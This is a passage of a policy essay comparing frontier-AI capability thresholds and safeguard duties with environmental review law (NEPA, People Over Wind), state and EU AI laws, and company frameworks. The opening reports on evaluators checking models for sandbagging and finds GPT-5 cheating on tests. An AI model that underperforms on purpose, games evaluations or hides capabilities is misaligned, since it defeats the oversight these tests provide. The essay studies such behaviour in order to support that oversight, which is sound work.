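Evaluators can check whether a model is sandbagging, or underperforming on purpose. In its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), METR says it used AI to review the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5 and concluded that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the test results could be misleading. METR's review found many cases of GPT-5 cheating, which can raise a score above a model's true ability, so test scores can be too high as well as too low. Reviewing written reasoning is less useful if a model can reason without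 writing its thoughts down. The limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include the possibility that models have stronger hidden capabilities, or recognize evaluations more often, than the company believes.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose a developer thinks before testing that there is a 10 percent chance its model is dangerous. Its test catches 70 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5 percent of safe ones. Of 1,000 such models, 100 would be dangerous and the test would miss 30 of them. It would correctly clear 855 of the 900 safe ones. The chance that a model with a clean result is dangerous is therefore

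30 / (30 + 855) ≈ 3.4%

Passing the test lowers the probability that the model is dangerous by about two-thirds, to 3.4 percent. That is still above the 1 percent cutoff for added safeguards, so under this rule the developer should add them even though the model passed. The cutoff is based on invented values for how bad a false alarm and a miss would be.

The result depends heavily on the developer's estimate before testing.

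| Chance of danger before the test | Chance after a clean result |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% |
| 3% | 1.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 30% | 12% |

A phrase like "sufficiently far away" is useful because when a model is far below a threshold, even a mediocre test can show that it hasn't crossed it. As models approach the threshold, the same result from that test is no longer enough to show this.

If the initial chance that a model is dangerous is 10 percent, a test would have to catch about 92 percent of dangerous models for a clean result to lower that chance below 1 percent. A second clean result from an independent test of equal quality would lower the chance to 1.1 percent, but tests are rarely independent, so repeating them usually helps less. Evaluators who use weak prompts in one test may well use them in the next, and a model that hides an ability once (sandbagging) may do so again. If sandbagging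 reduced the share of dangerous models caught from 70 to 40 percent, a single clean result would leave a 6.6 percent chance of danger.

A positive result also leaves doubt. The test would flag 70 dangerous models and 45 safe ones, so a flagged model would have a 61 percent chance of being dangerous. A company that required 90 percent certainty before taking precautions would take none even after a positive result.

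The initial estimate of 10 percent is the weak point because it is a judgment. A developer that started from 2 percent would finish below the cutoff after any clean result. Developers should therefore record their initial estimate and their reasons for it before they see the scores.

### The AI-research threshold in November 2026

Doubling the pace of AI progress is one way for AI to meet Anthropic's threshold for automated research, but tests of a single model can't show whether this has happened. The company and its outside reviewers had been arguing about the evidence since spring.

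In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the company's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted a missing answer as a no. METR agreed partly because of its own tests and partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating a key field of research since its release. If the developer has the burden of proof, an argument like Anthropic's fails even when its conclusion is right. Evidence that emerges after a release also comes too late to inform the decision to release.

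The dispute over the pace of progress came to a head in the fall.

| Date in 2026 | Statement |
|---|---|
| August | Anthropic reports that AI is speeding up its progress, but by less than a factor of 2 |
| November 2 | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
| November 5 | METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled |
| November 9 | Anthropic states that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, does not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain" |
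| November 10 | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models |

Anthropic gave METR about 11 weeks of access to internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026). According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the data included benchmark scores for unreleased models, though METR did not test those models itself. METR also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

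The public evidence for "twice" is mixed:

- METR's main analysis of Anthropic's capability index gives a factor of 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8.
- Other assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well.
- Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

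METR's team would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. A slow stretch at Anthropic before late 2025 may also have made the later speed-up look larger than it was. Chan and Huamani (2026) note in their Associated Press report, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, outside research group*, that progress on tasks with clear answers may not carry over to messier work.

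METR also relied on evidence that the public can't see. Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR had found most informative, explaining that the details could help other developers go faster. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump, at the first Mythos model, and otherwise an unchanged trend. The scores of unreleased models make a lasting acceleration more likely.

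Anthropic's threshold also depends on what is causing the acceleration. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute, and its subjective estimate was that AI accounts for roughly 80 percent of the current acceleration. One employee named hiring as probably the biggest factor. But Anthropic's policy requires only that it be "plausible" that automation is substantially responsible, and METR's evidence easily meets that standard.

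Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, offers a rough check on the estimate. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. If training compute grows no faster than before, doubling overall progress requires algorithms to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labor and experiment compute matter equally, the speed-up in labor has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms:

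2² = 4 to 3² = 9

Cotra calculates that doubling overall progress would require people to work about 10 times faster, allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster. The closeness of the two figures is weak evidence, since one comes from a very simple model and the other from emoji votes on Slack. The calculation is more useful for showing that people could become 12 times faster while overall progress only doubles.

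Anthropic's statements of November 9 and 10 are compatible as well. In a check dated September 23, METR (2026) found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with verifiable answers, but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research. A model can fall well short of replacing researchers and still help them move twice as fast. But a reader who saw only the system card would have got a misleading picture of how close the company was. Mowshowitz (2026) responded to that part of the card in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, under the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here".

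The standard of proof largely determines when Anthropic counts as having crossed its threshold. In the private version of its August report, the company gave a central estimate just below 2 and wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the report. Under a fair-argument test, this evidence would have been enough to treat the threshold as crossed in August. Under *Waddenzee*, the date would be the first day on which Anthropic could not exclude a doubling, which may have been earlier. Under a "more likely than not" standard, the threshold had probably not been crossed by mid-July, because most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards that view, according to Zinner. A reviewer who deferred to the company would have accepted its public figure until November. A three-month delay matters here because, at twice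 the old pace, it allows six months' worth of progress.

Anthropic's wording sets a strict standard for the doubling, which the company must "observe or expect", and a loose one for the role of AI, which need only be plausible. A drafter who wanted an early trigger could use "plausible" for both.

Relying on a forecast did bring the date forward, and Anthropic had reason not to rely on observation alone. According to Zinner, Anthropic told investors on November 2 that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. But outsiders can't check the forecast, because the November 10 filing does not identify the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, and forecasts for future models were among the evidence it had redacted from METR's assessment. A company that relies on a forecast should at least publish the predicted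 figure and its date, so that others can later compare it with what happened.

### The cost of acting on doubt

A low standard of proof produces many false alarms. In the worked example, if a developer added safeguards to all 885 models with clean results, 855 of them would not need the safeguards. Unnecessary safeguards make those models less useful. In September 2026 Anthropic acknowledged that its wide safety margin meant the cyber safeguards on Fable 5.1 would continue to block some harmless requests. A security engineer trying to fix a flaw, for example, might be refused help.

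Safeguards can be worthwhile even if about 97 percent of the models they are applied to are harmless, because a miss does more harm than a false alarm. With the invented losses used for the 1 percent cutoff, 855 false alarms at 10 units each total 8,550 units. If the safeguards worked, they would prevent 30 misses at 990 units each, or 29,700 units. Critics who show years later that a particular model was safe have not shown that the safeguards were a mistake. They would have to show that the burden was too high given what the developer knew at the time.

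A company can also reduce the harm from a false alarm. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two forms. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone, while organizations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply to use Mythos. This arrangement helps a hospital laboratory more than a student or a small firm that can't get through the application.

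A less obvious drawback of precaution is that it does little to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that when one of its models crossed an important threshold, it could use the evidence to press other companies and governments to act. Failing to rule out a dangerous capability is weak evidence for that purpose, because a skeptical rival can answer that better tests would have ruled it out. Developers could state whether they have shown that a model is dangerous or are only treating it as dangerous, and continue testing after the safeguards are in place.

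The burden of proof also affects how well developers test. If a developer has to act only when danger is proven, it benefits from weak tests because they seldom find proof. If it must act unless it can rule out the danger, weak tests cost it money, so it has a reason to improve them. The developer is also best placed to determine whether the model is dangerous, because it has the model, the training records and the staff. But it might stop testing and put the same safeguards on everything, so it should have to keep testing regardless.

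These arguments are weaker when the duty is to withhold a model. Hardly any developer could show beyond reasonable scientific doubt that a frontier model was harmless, so the *Waddenzee* standard for permits would block nearly all frontier models, including many that would do a lot of good. With the invented costs, the cutoff for withholding was 10 percent. A model with a 3.4 percent chance of being dangerous would need safeguards, but its developer could still release it.

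## Attaching obligations and crediting safeguards

A developer whose model crosses a threshold may argue that the model should count as below it because safeguards will remove most of the danger. American environmental law usually accepts this kind of argument if the promised safeguards are credible, while European law rejects it for protected natural sites.

### Promises that avoid a full study

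Under NEPA, an agency can issue a mitigated FONSI, which depends on promised measures to reduce a project's effects below the threshold. The D.C. Circuit accepted this practice in *Cabinet Mountains Wilderness v. Peterson* (1982), where the Forest Service had attached conditions to exploratory drilling in Montana grizzly bear habitat to protect the bears. The court held that a project stays below the threshold if such measures fully compensate for its possible harm.

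The practice gives agencies a good reason to reduce harm early, because a seasonal closure costs much less than a two-year study. However, the agency benefits from its promise as soon as it signs the finding, and it may never keep that promise.

In January 2011, CEQ issued nonbinding guidance on making these promises credible. It said an agency should promise only measures that it has the authority to require and expects to have the money for. The agency should state what each measure must achieve, monitor the results and publish them. If a measure fails while the agency still has a decision to make about the project, the agency may need to prepare an EIS after all. CEQ put similar requirements into its rules in 2024 but withdrew all its rules in 2025.

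Courts have also refused to credit untested mitigation. In *National Parks & Conservation Association v. Babbitt* (2001), the National Park Service wanted to let up to 72 percent more cruise ships into Glacier Bay, Alaska. It relied on mitigation to avoid an EIS, although it did not know how the extra ships would affect wildlife and planned to find out after they arrived. The Ninth Circuit called this "exactly backwards" and required an EIS.

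Full studies can also credit mitigation without justification. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh et al., 2020) examined statements from seven countries, looking at the area and period they covered, the mitigation they proposed and which effects they classed as significant. The statements classed few effects as significant. Developers may have designed out the worst harm, or the methods may have been biased against finding any. The second explanation is plausible, because the statements often described mitigation as effective without justifying the claim, and some measures were mitigation in name only. The study examined documents rather than finished projects, so its results don't show how much harm the measures prevented.

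### A rule against counting mitigation early

The CJEU took a stricter approach in *People Over Wind* (2018). Ireland's state forestry company, Coillte, planned to lay a cable connecting a wind farm to the grid. Silt from the work could have reached a river containing the critically endangered Nore pearl mussel. Coillte's consultants took protective measures into account and concluded that the cable did not need a full assessment under the habitats directive.

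The CJEU ruled that when authorities screen a project, they can't take into account measures intended to avoid or reduce its harm to a protected site. A project that needs such measures probably threatens the site, which is what screening is supposed to detect. Authorities should wait until the full assessment to examine whether the measures will work.

The rule has limits. For ordinary projects, the EU's environmental impact directive lets authorities consider preventive measures at screening. In 2023 the CJEU also let authorities screening under the habitats directive count standard features that developers include in every project of the same type, such as a housing estate's normal drainage, if their purpose isn't to protect the site. Without that exception, a harmless project might need a full assessment because authorities couldn't count its drainage at screening. Under the rule, a developer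 that adds good protection early must still pay for the full assessment.

The equivalent for AI would be to test a model without its safeguards and consider them only after deciding whether the model had crossed the threshold. OpenAI partly does this by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses dangerous requests. But its framework doesn't cover a deployment if an existing safeguards report already addresses the risks of every threshold the deployment might reach. Existing safeguards can therefore exempt a minor update from review, but not a new frontier model that OpenAI plans to release.

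### What the AI laws require

California's SB 53 has two tiers of duties.

| Who must comply | Main duties |
|---|---|
| Every frontier developer | Publish basic information about a new model, such as its intended uses; report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; make no misleading statements about catastrophic risk; protect whistleblowers |
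| Large frontier developers, in addition | Publish and follow a safety framework; summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model; regularly send the state summaries of risks from internal use; give staff an anonymous way to report dangers |

SB 53 does not require any particular safeguard for any capability. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Trust but Verify* that the law relies on companies to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. One purpose is to produce evidence for later laws. This approach makes sense if lawmakers don't yet know which safeguards work, but it leaves each company's own framework to determine whether the company must hold back a dangerous model.

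New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to publish a framework too, but shortens the deadline for reporting incidents to 72 hours. The legislature's original version also barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed that ban. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

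The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a duty of restraint. The code is voluntary, but signing it is one way to show compliance with the AI Act. For models with systemic risk, a signatory must send the EU's AI Office a safety framework and a report on each model. It must also define tiers of risk, based at least partly on capability. The code's weakness is that the company itself proposes which tiers are acceptable. If a model's risk isn't acceptable once a safety margin is included, the company must reduce it before going ahead, and may have to restrict or withdraw the model. Deadlines for a first incident report range from two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for some other serious harms.

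### What the companies require of themselves

OpenAI's 2025 framework attaches different duties to its two capability levels.

| Level | During development | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| High, biology and chemistry | Security controls | Safeguards against misuse |
| High, cyberattacks | Security controls; safeguards against misaligned behavior before large-scale internal use | Safeguards against misuse |
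| High, AI research | Security controls | No specific safeguard listed |
| Critical, all three areas | Halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls, then apply them | The same high standard of safeguards |

The halt at the Critical level lasts only until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would be adequate. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level of cyber capability in its model Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), the company paused internal activities that fell short of stricter security requirements and planned to slow development until it had the right safeguards. On September 1, it confirmed that Astra had reached the Critical level.

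Two days later OpenAI released Astra broadly, with protections that its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as significantly strengthened. It planned to limit the most advanced cyber features to a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI had started on the safeguards while still unsure whether Astra would cross a threshold, as its framework requires when crossing seems likely. But the release came only 27 days after the first announcement, so reaching the company's highest danger level did not keep the model off the market for long.

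Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20 percent in computing overhead. OpenAI also acknowledges "great cost and delays to frontier research" from securing the environments where it trains and tests models. A company that takes on such expense and delay while its rivals don't has a reason to want either a weaker duty or a law that covers everyone.

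OpenAI has since moved toward duties triggered by a stage of work rather than a capability. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* describes containing models during research, testing their alignment and monitoring them closely during internal use, and adding protection against large-scale misuse at release. In September, the company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Such a requirement avoids disputes over whether a model has crossed a threshold, but imposes the same paperwork on safe and dangerous runs.

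Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it recommends for all frontier developers.

| When AI systems could | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Maintain or improve its current misuse filters, access controls and security | Make a strong argument that neither using the product nor stealing the model will make individuals and small teams significantly more dangerous |
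| Replace scarce experts in developing novel weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and share policy proposals with governments | Make the same argument for well-funded teams |
| Sabotage high-stakes work | Report on its systems' abilities, behavior and monitoring | Make a strong argument that they won't commit sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely |
| Automate or dramatically accelerate AI research | Log and analyze all critical AI development, pursue ambitious security research and publish risk reports with outside review | Protect against state-backed attackers and the company's own insiders, including its chief executive |

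The gap between Anthropic's recommendations and its own plans grows with the danger. Anthropic expects to meet its recommendation for known weapons continuously. For automated research, it expects to lead the industry in reducing risk but can't guarantee how safe such advanced AI will be. Many of its plans are in a safety roadmap, which it describes as a set of public goals rather than "hard commitments". Missing one of these goals therefore doesn't oblige the company to stop.

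### Waiting periods

Some duties can apply without any finding that a model is dangerous. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes principles for AI legislation that include a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. Under the proposal, after a developer produces a significantly more capable frontier model, nobody could use it to improve the capabilities of later models until a waiting period had passed. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

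Anthropic is trying a much shorter version. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on improving later models. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that the company may extend the period over time.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how far each wait would push back two milestones.

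| Waiting period | Full automation of AI research | Automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

These are medians from very uncertain forecasts. The figures for the longer wait generously assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement. The delays are modest because researchers keep working with the previous model during the wait. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, calls the 14-day offer inadequate and imagines six more generations of Claude. Six 14-day waits total 84 days, but they would slow progress by less than that if researchers kept working.

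A wait also gives outsiders time to examine a model before it influences the next one. Two weeks is too short for that. Anthropic's policy asks external reviewers to comment on a risk report within 30 days, and METR had about 11 weeks of access for its assessment of the company's pace. A 90-day wait would be long enough for either, although METR was studying the whole company rather than one model.

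The 14-day rule also has gaps. It covers only models that advance the frontier, so a developer could make a series of small improvements and treat none of them as an advance. It starts after training, so it is unclear whether researchers can use unfinished versions before then. A statute should cover both cumulative improvements and unfinished versions, and the 14 days should start when outside evaluators receive the model.

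Anthropic also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lifland estimates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continued. But such a delay can still improve safety. The Straits Times reports that the postponement helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

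### One large duty or several small ones

The more a duty costs, the more a developer gains by staying below the threshold that triggers it. Suppose each extra point on a capability scale is worth $10 million to a developer, and reaching 50 points triggers a duty costing $100 million. A developer planning a 54-point model would gain $40 million from the last four points but pay $100 million for them. It would do better to stop just short of 50, as would any developer planning a model between 50 and 60 points.

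A regulator could instead replace the single duty with five that cost $20 million each, at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 points. The developer of the 54-point model would then pay $20 million to gain $40 million, so it would build the model and comply. A developer planning a 51-point model would still stop short of the 50-point threshold, but no developer would give up more than two points to avoid a duty.

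Smaller duties matter even more when a company judges its own models. Under the single duty, reading a borderline result as 49 instead of 50 saves $100 million. With five duties it saves $20 million, so managers have less reason to pressure the evaluators.

A strong incentive to stay below a threshold can be useful. Under the National Environmental Policy Act, agencies adopt real mitigation partly to avoid preparing an environmental impact statement. If a developer stays below a biological threshold by removing a model's knowledge of pathogens, the threshold has worked. The incentive is harmful when a developer can stay below the threshold without reducing the danger, as it can with thresholds based on training compute or pretraining loss. Large obligations are therefore better suited to measures that are hard to manipulate.

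Graduated duties have drawbacks too. The 54-point model would have only the first of the five sets of safeguards, which may not be enough. Regulators would have to define and defend five thresholds, and each would produce borderline cases. Having more tiers than the tests can distinguish brings no benefit, and if the tests were accurate only to within five points, evaluators would often put models in the wrong ten-point band.

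Some duties are also hard to phase in. Someone who steals a model's weights needs to succeed only once, so half the necessary security may give much less than half the protection. Testing, disclosure and monitoring are easier to increase in steps. A sensible schedule would require notice and standard tests at a low level, then full security well before a model could cause a catastrophe. It would reserve the power to withhold a model for cases where the safeguards aren't good enough.

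OpenAI has proposed a shared version of this approach, in which developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards at each successive threshold before going further (*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI*, 2026). Shared rules would reduce the competitive disadvantage of complying, but the proposal does not specify where the first threshold should be or how a developer would pass the check.

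### Raw capability and residual risk

A threshold on raw capability depends on what a model could do without safeguards. A threshold on residual risk depends on the danger that remains after the safeguards:

residual risk = raw risk × (1 − share of harm the safeguards prevent)

Two very different models can have the same residual risk. The units in this example are invented.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
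|---|---|---|
| Raw risk | 100 | 2 |
| Share of harm prevented | 99% | 50% |
| Residual risk | 1 | 1 |
| Residual risk if safeguards prevent 4 points less | 5 | 1.08 |
| Risk if someone steals the model and removes its safeguards | 100 | 2 |

A residual-risk threshold treats these models alike, which hides how much the stronger one depends on its safeguards. If its developer slightly overestimates how well those safeguards work, the stronger model is five times as dangerous as the developer believed. The same error hardly changes the risk from the weaker model.

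Measuring only raw capability leaves out safeguards. A developer that publishes a model's weights gets the same result as one that offers an equally capable model behind strong filters, although the first creates much more danger. If crossing the threshold led to the same penalty whatever the safeguards, developers would also have little reason to improve them.

The two measures work best in sequence, as they do under *People Over Wind*. Raw capability should decide whether a developer owes a full assessment, and residual risk should decide whether it can release the model. Anthropic's risk reports roughly follow this pattern, since they must cover whether the company has crossed its capability thresholds and how much risk remains after mitigation. OpenAI similarly determines a model's capability first, then reviews the remaining risk in a safeguards report.

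Neither OpenAI's policy nor Anthropic's fully meets the standard of the 2011 guidance on mitigation. OpenAI sets a measure of effectiveness and a passing level for each safeguard, and reviews safeguards if it finds reasonable evidence that they aren't working. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also provides for assessing risk after release, using evidence from monitoring and incidents. But OpenAI's 2025 framework doesn't require the company to withdraw a model when a safeguard fails. Anthropic must either keep its practices in line with its risk reports or report noteworthy changes. It can therefore weaken a promised safeguard and disclose that later, though it should try to avoid a significant lasting increase in risk.

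A developer should have to prove that a safeguard works before getting credit for it. If 1 in 100 attacks on a filter succeeded, testers who made 300 independent attempts would have about a 95 percent chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Three hundred failures in a row are good evidence that fewer than 1 percent of such attacks succeed. Equally good evidence for a rate below 0.1 percent would take about 3,000 failures in a row. Even a 1 percent success rate may be too high, because an attacker who can make 100 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so their chances may be better. The developer can rely on the filter much more if it also detects repeated attacks and suspends the account after the first few.

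When anyone can download a model, the developer can't monitor its use or suspend accounts, and users can remove many of the safeguards. An assessment of such a model should therefore give credit only for protection that a determined user can't remove, which may be very little.

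## Deciding who judges and how the judgment is challenged

Federal agencies and AI developers both judge themselves, but outsiders can challenge an agency's judgment in court. The AI safety laws give the public no similar right when a developer decides that its model is below a capability threshold.

### Suing over a finding of no significant impact

NEPA gives nobody a right to sue, so opponents sue under the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets people challenge the final decisions of most federal agencies. Suppose the Forest Service writes an environmental assessment (EA) for a gravel mine, makes a finding of no significant impact (FONSI) and approves the mine, but a fishing club thinks the mine needs an environmental impact statement (EIS).

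The club must first show that it has standing, meaning a concrete stake in the case. It has one if a member regularly fishes the river and the mine would probably spoil it. Caring about rivers in general isn't enough. The club should also have made its argument while the agency was taking comments, because judges often disregard objections that the agency had no chance to answer. The usual deadline for suing has been six years, but the permitting law of December 2026 cuts it to 150 days for NEPA lawsuits, according to Joule Post.

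The judge normally holds no trial and works from the administrative record, which is the material the agency had when it decided, such as the EA, the data, the public comments and the staff's analysis. The club can't use a study it commissions after the approval, and the Forest Service can't defend the approval with reasons it thought of later. If nobody at the agency considered how silt would affect spawning trout, the judge will be able to see that from the record.

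The judge decides only whether the agency's finding was arbitrary or capricious, not whether the mine would harm the trout. That standard has been easier for agencies to meet since *Seven County*, the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling on the Utah oil railway.

If the club wins, the judge sends the decision back to the agency, which lawyers call a remand. The judge usually annuls the approval too, which stops the mine until the agency decides again. If the error is minor or annulment would be very disruptive, the judge may leave the approval in force, and digging can continue while the agency repairs its study. Either way, the agency may approve the same mine again after expanding the study, even if the club won on every point. To stop the work before the case ends, the club needs a preliminary injunction, and must show, among other things, that it is likely to win and would otherwise suffer irreparable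 harm.

Courts do not automatically annul an agency's action when they find errors in it. In *Recent NEPA Case Law (2025)*, Danko, Hernandez and Wagner found three federal appeals decisions that year about the right remedy, and the court did not annul the agency's action in any of them. In one, the D.C. Circuit let gas projects in Texas keep their approvals because the errors were fixable and annulment would have severely disrupted the projects. Another concerned a plan for tourist flights over national parks near San Francisco. Immediate annulment would have removed the plan's protections and left the groups that won the case worse off than if they had never sued.

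A judge who found that a developer had released an AI model without a proper assessment would face the same choice about whether to order its withdrawal. Withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses rely on would disrupt them, and it would achieve almost nothing if the developer had published the weights. A right to challenge a developer's judgment is therefore much more useful before release than after it.

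### How often agencies win

Agencies win most NEPA cases. The 2025 appeals decisions that Danko and colleagues counted divide as follows.

| Decisions in 2025 | Agency won | Mixed result | Agency lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 31 counted | 22 | 6 | 3 |
| Cases about an EA (15) | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| After *Seven County* (12) | 11 | 1 | 0 |

The list of decisions after *Seven County* has 13 entries, but the majority in one did not rule on NEPA. By subtraction, agencies won 11 of the 19 earlier decisions, or 58 percent, compared with 92 percent afterwards. Some of the tallies conflict slightly, so the 58 percent may be off by a case or two. The types of case also differed. For example, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission won all eight of its cases that year, four of them after *Seven County*. Still, several later opinions expressly relied on the Supreme Court's call for deference, so the ruling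 probably explains part of the change.

Agencies won 83 percent of the cases about an EIS, which is the full study, and 60 percent of those about an EA. A decision to skip the EIS is therefore harder to defend, which gives an agency a reason to do one when it is unsure whether a project needs it.

These figures don't measure how often agencies make mistakes, because opponents choose which projects to challenge, agencies sometimes redo a weak study instead of defending it, and the count excludes cases that ended in the district courts. Agencies have won all 18 NEPA cases at the Supreme Court.

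### Whether lawsuits mainly buy delay

Critics argue that opponents sue to delay projects, since a lender may refuse to finance one until the case is over. In *Seven County*, Kavanaugh complained that NEPA had become a "blunt and haphazard tool" for slowing construction. That case concerned a Utah railway that the Surface Transportation Board approved in December 2021. The Board won in the Supreme Court in May 2025, almost three and a half years later, which is longer than the 2.2 years the median EIS took in 2024.

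But few projects end up in court. In the years for which GAO had figures, opponents filed roughly 100 to 130 NEPA cases a year, while agencies wrote more than 10,000 EAs and EISs. If 1 percent of studies led to a lawsuit and each lawsuit caused three years of delay, the average delay would be

0.01 × 3 × 365 ≈ 11 days

The average hides differences between projects, because opponents mostly sue over large or controversial ones. It also leaves out what agencies do to avoid being sued. Lawsuits can't directly cause the 2.2 years, because an agency finishes its EIS before anyone can challenge it. Fear of a lawsuit can still add time, since agencies write longer studies when they expect a judge to look for gaps, as New York's congestion charge suggests. Agencies also wait for fieldwork, money, other agencies and developers who change their plans, and nobody has convincingly separated these causes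 of delay.

Defenders of litigation mainly argue that the same fear improves decisions, and agencies did write fuller reviews once courts began to enforce NEPA. Lawsuits can also expose serious omissions. In January 2025 the D.C. Circuit ruled against the federal agency that regulates hazardous cargo, which had decided it could allow trains to carry liquefied natural gas without an EIS. The agency had not looked hard enough at public safety, even though an accident could be catastrophic.

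*Seven County* partly tests both arguments. If fear of judges makes studies long, they should get shorter now that agencies usually win in court. If that fear also improves the studies, more projects should now cause harm that the studies missed. The evidence will be hard to interpret because in 2023 Congress separately limited most environmental impact statements to 150 pages and two years.

Three years in court would be longer than the commercial life of most AI models. A useful right to sue would need a filing deadline of a few weeks and a quick ruling. It should start with modest remedies, such as an order to run a missing test, so that a weak case can't delay a release for long.

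### Who can enforce the AI laws

Under SB 53, only California's attorney general can sue a developer for a civil penalty. A large frontier developer may have to pay up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, report an incident or follow its own safety framework, or if it makes a misleading statement about any of these. Outsiders can complain to the attorney general but can't force a case. Employees can sue if the company punishes them for reporting a danger, but only over the punishment.

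New York's RAISE Act also relies on the attorney general, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the smallest that either law treats as large, takes in $1 million in about 18 hours. A company facing an expensive delay could treat one fine as an ordinary expense, though repeated violations would cost more and the publicity might cost more still.

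California law creates something like an administrative record. A developer can redact trade secrets and security details from the documents it publishes, but it must describe and justify the redactions and keep the originals for five years. The attorney general can seek those originals in an investigation, while a watchdog group has to argue from the redacted version.

### Rebutting the EU's presumption

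The EU AI Act gives providers a formal chance to contest how their models are classified. A provider whose model passes 10^25 FLOP must notify the European Commission within two weeks of doing so or of learning that it will. In the notification, the provider can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean that, exceptionally, it doesn't pose systemic risk. The provider has to substantiate these arguments, and if the Commission finds them inadequate, the model counts as having systemic risk.

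The early deadline makes this harder. A developer that plans a training run of 6 × 10^25 FLOP knows before the model exists that it will pass the threshold, so it has no test results to submit. It could predict weak performance from smaller models or from the kind of data it plans to use. The developer of a model trained only to forecast the weather, for instance, would have a much better case than the developer of a general chatbot, although the weather model may not count as general-purpose.

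If the Commission has designated a model that falls below the threshold, the provider can ask for reassessment after six months, but it must have objective, detailed and new reasons. A provider that still disagrees can challenge the Commission's decision in the EU's General Court. Other people have much less access to the court, because EU law generally lets them challenge a decision only if it concerns them "directly and individually". A public-interest group would therefore probably be unable to sue if the Commission wrongly accepted a rebuttal. Under NEPA, by contrast, most lawsuits come from people who want more study.

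The EU's penalties are also larger. The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the rules on general-purpose models. Three percent is about 11 days' revenue, compared with less than a day's under the American laws for a company of the same size.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026, a coding model became an early test of whether California can hold a company to its own framework. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as the first that the company treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. The model had passed OpenAI's thresholds on three sets of hacking tests. OpenAI said it could no longer rule out High capability, but did not claim that the results proved it.

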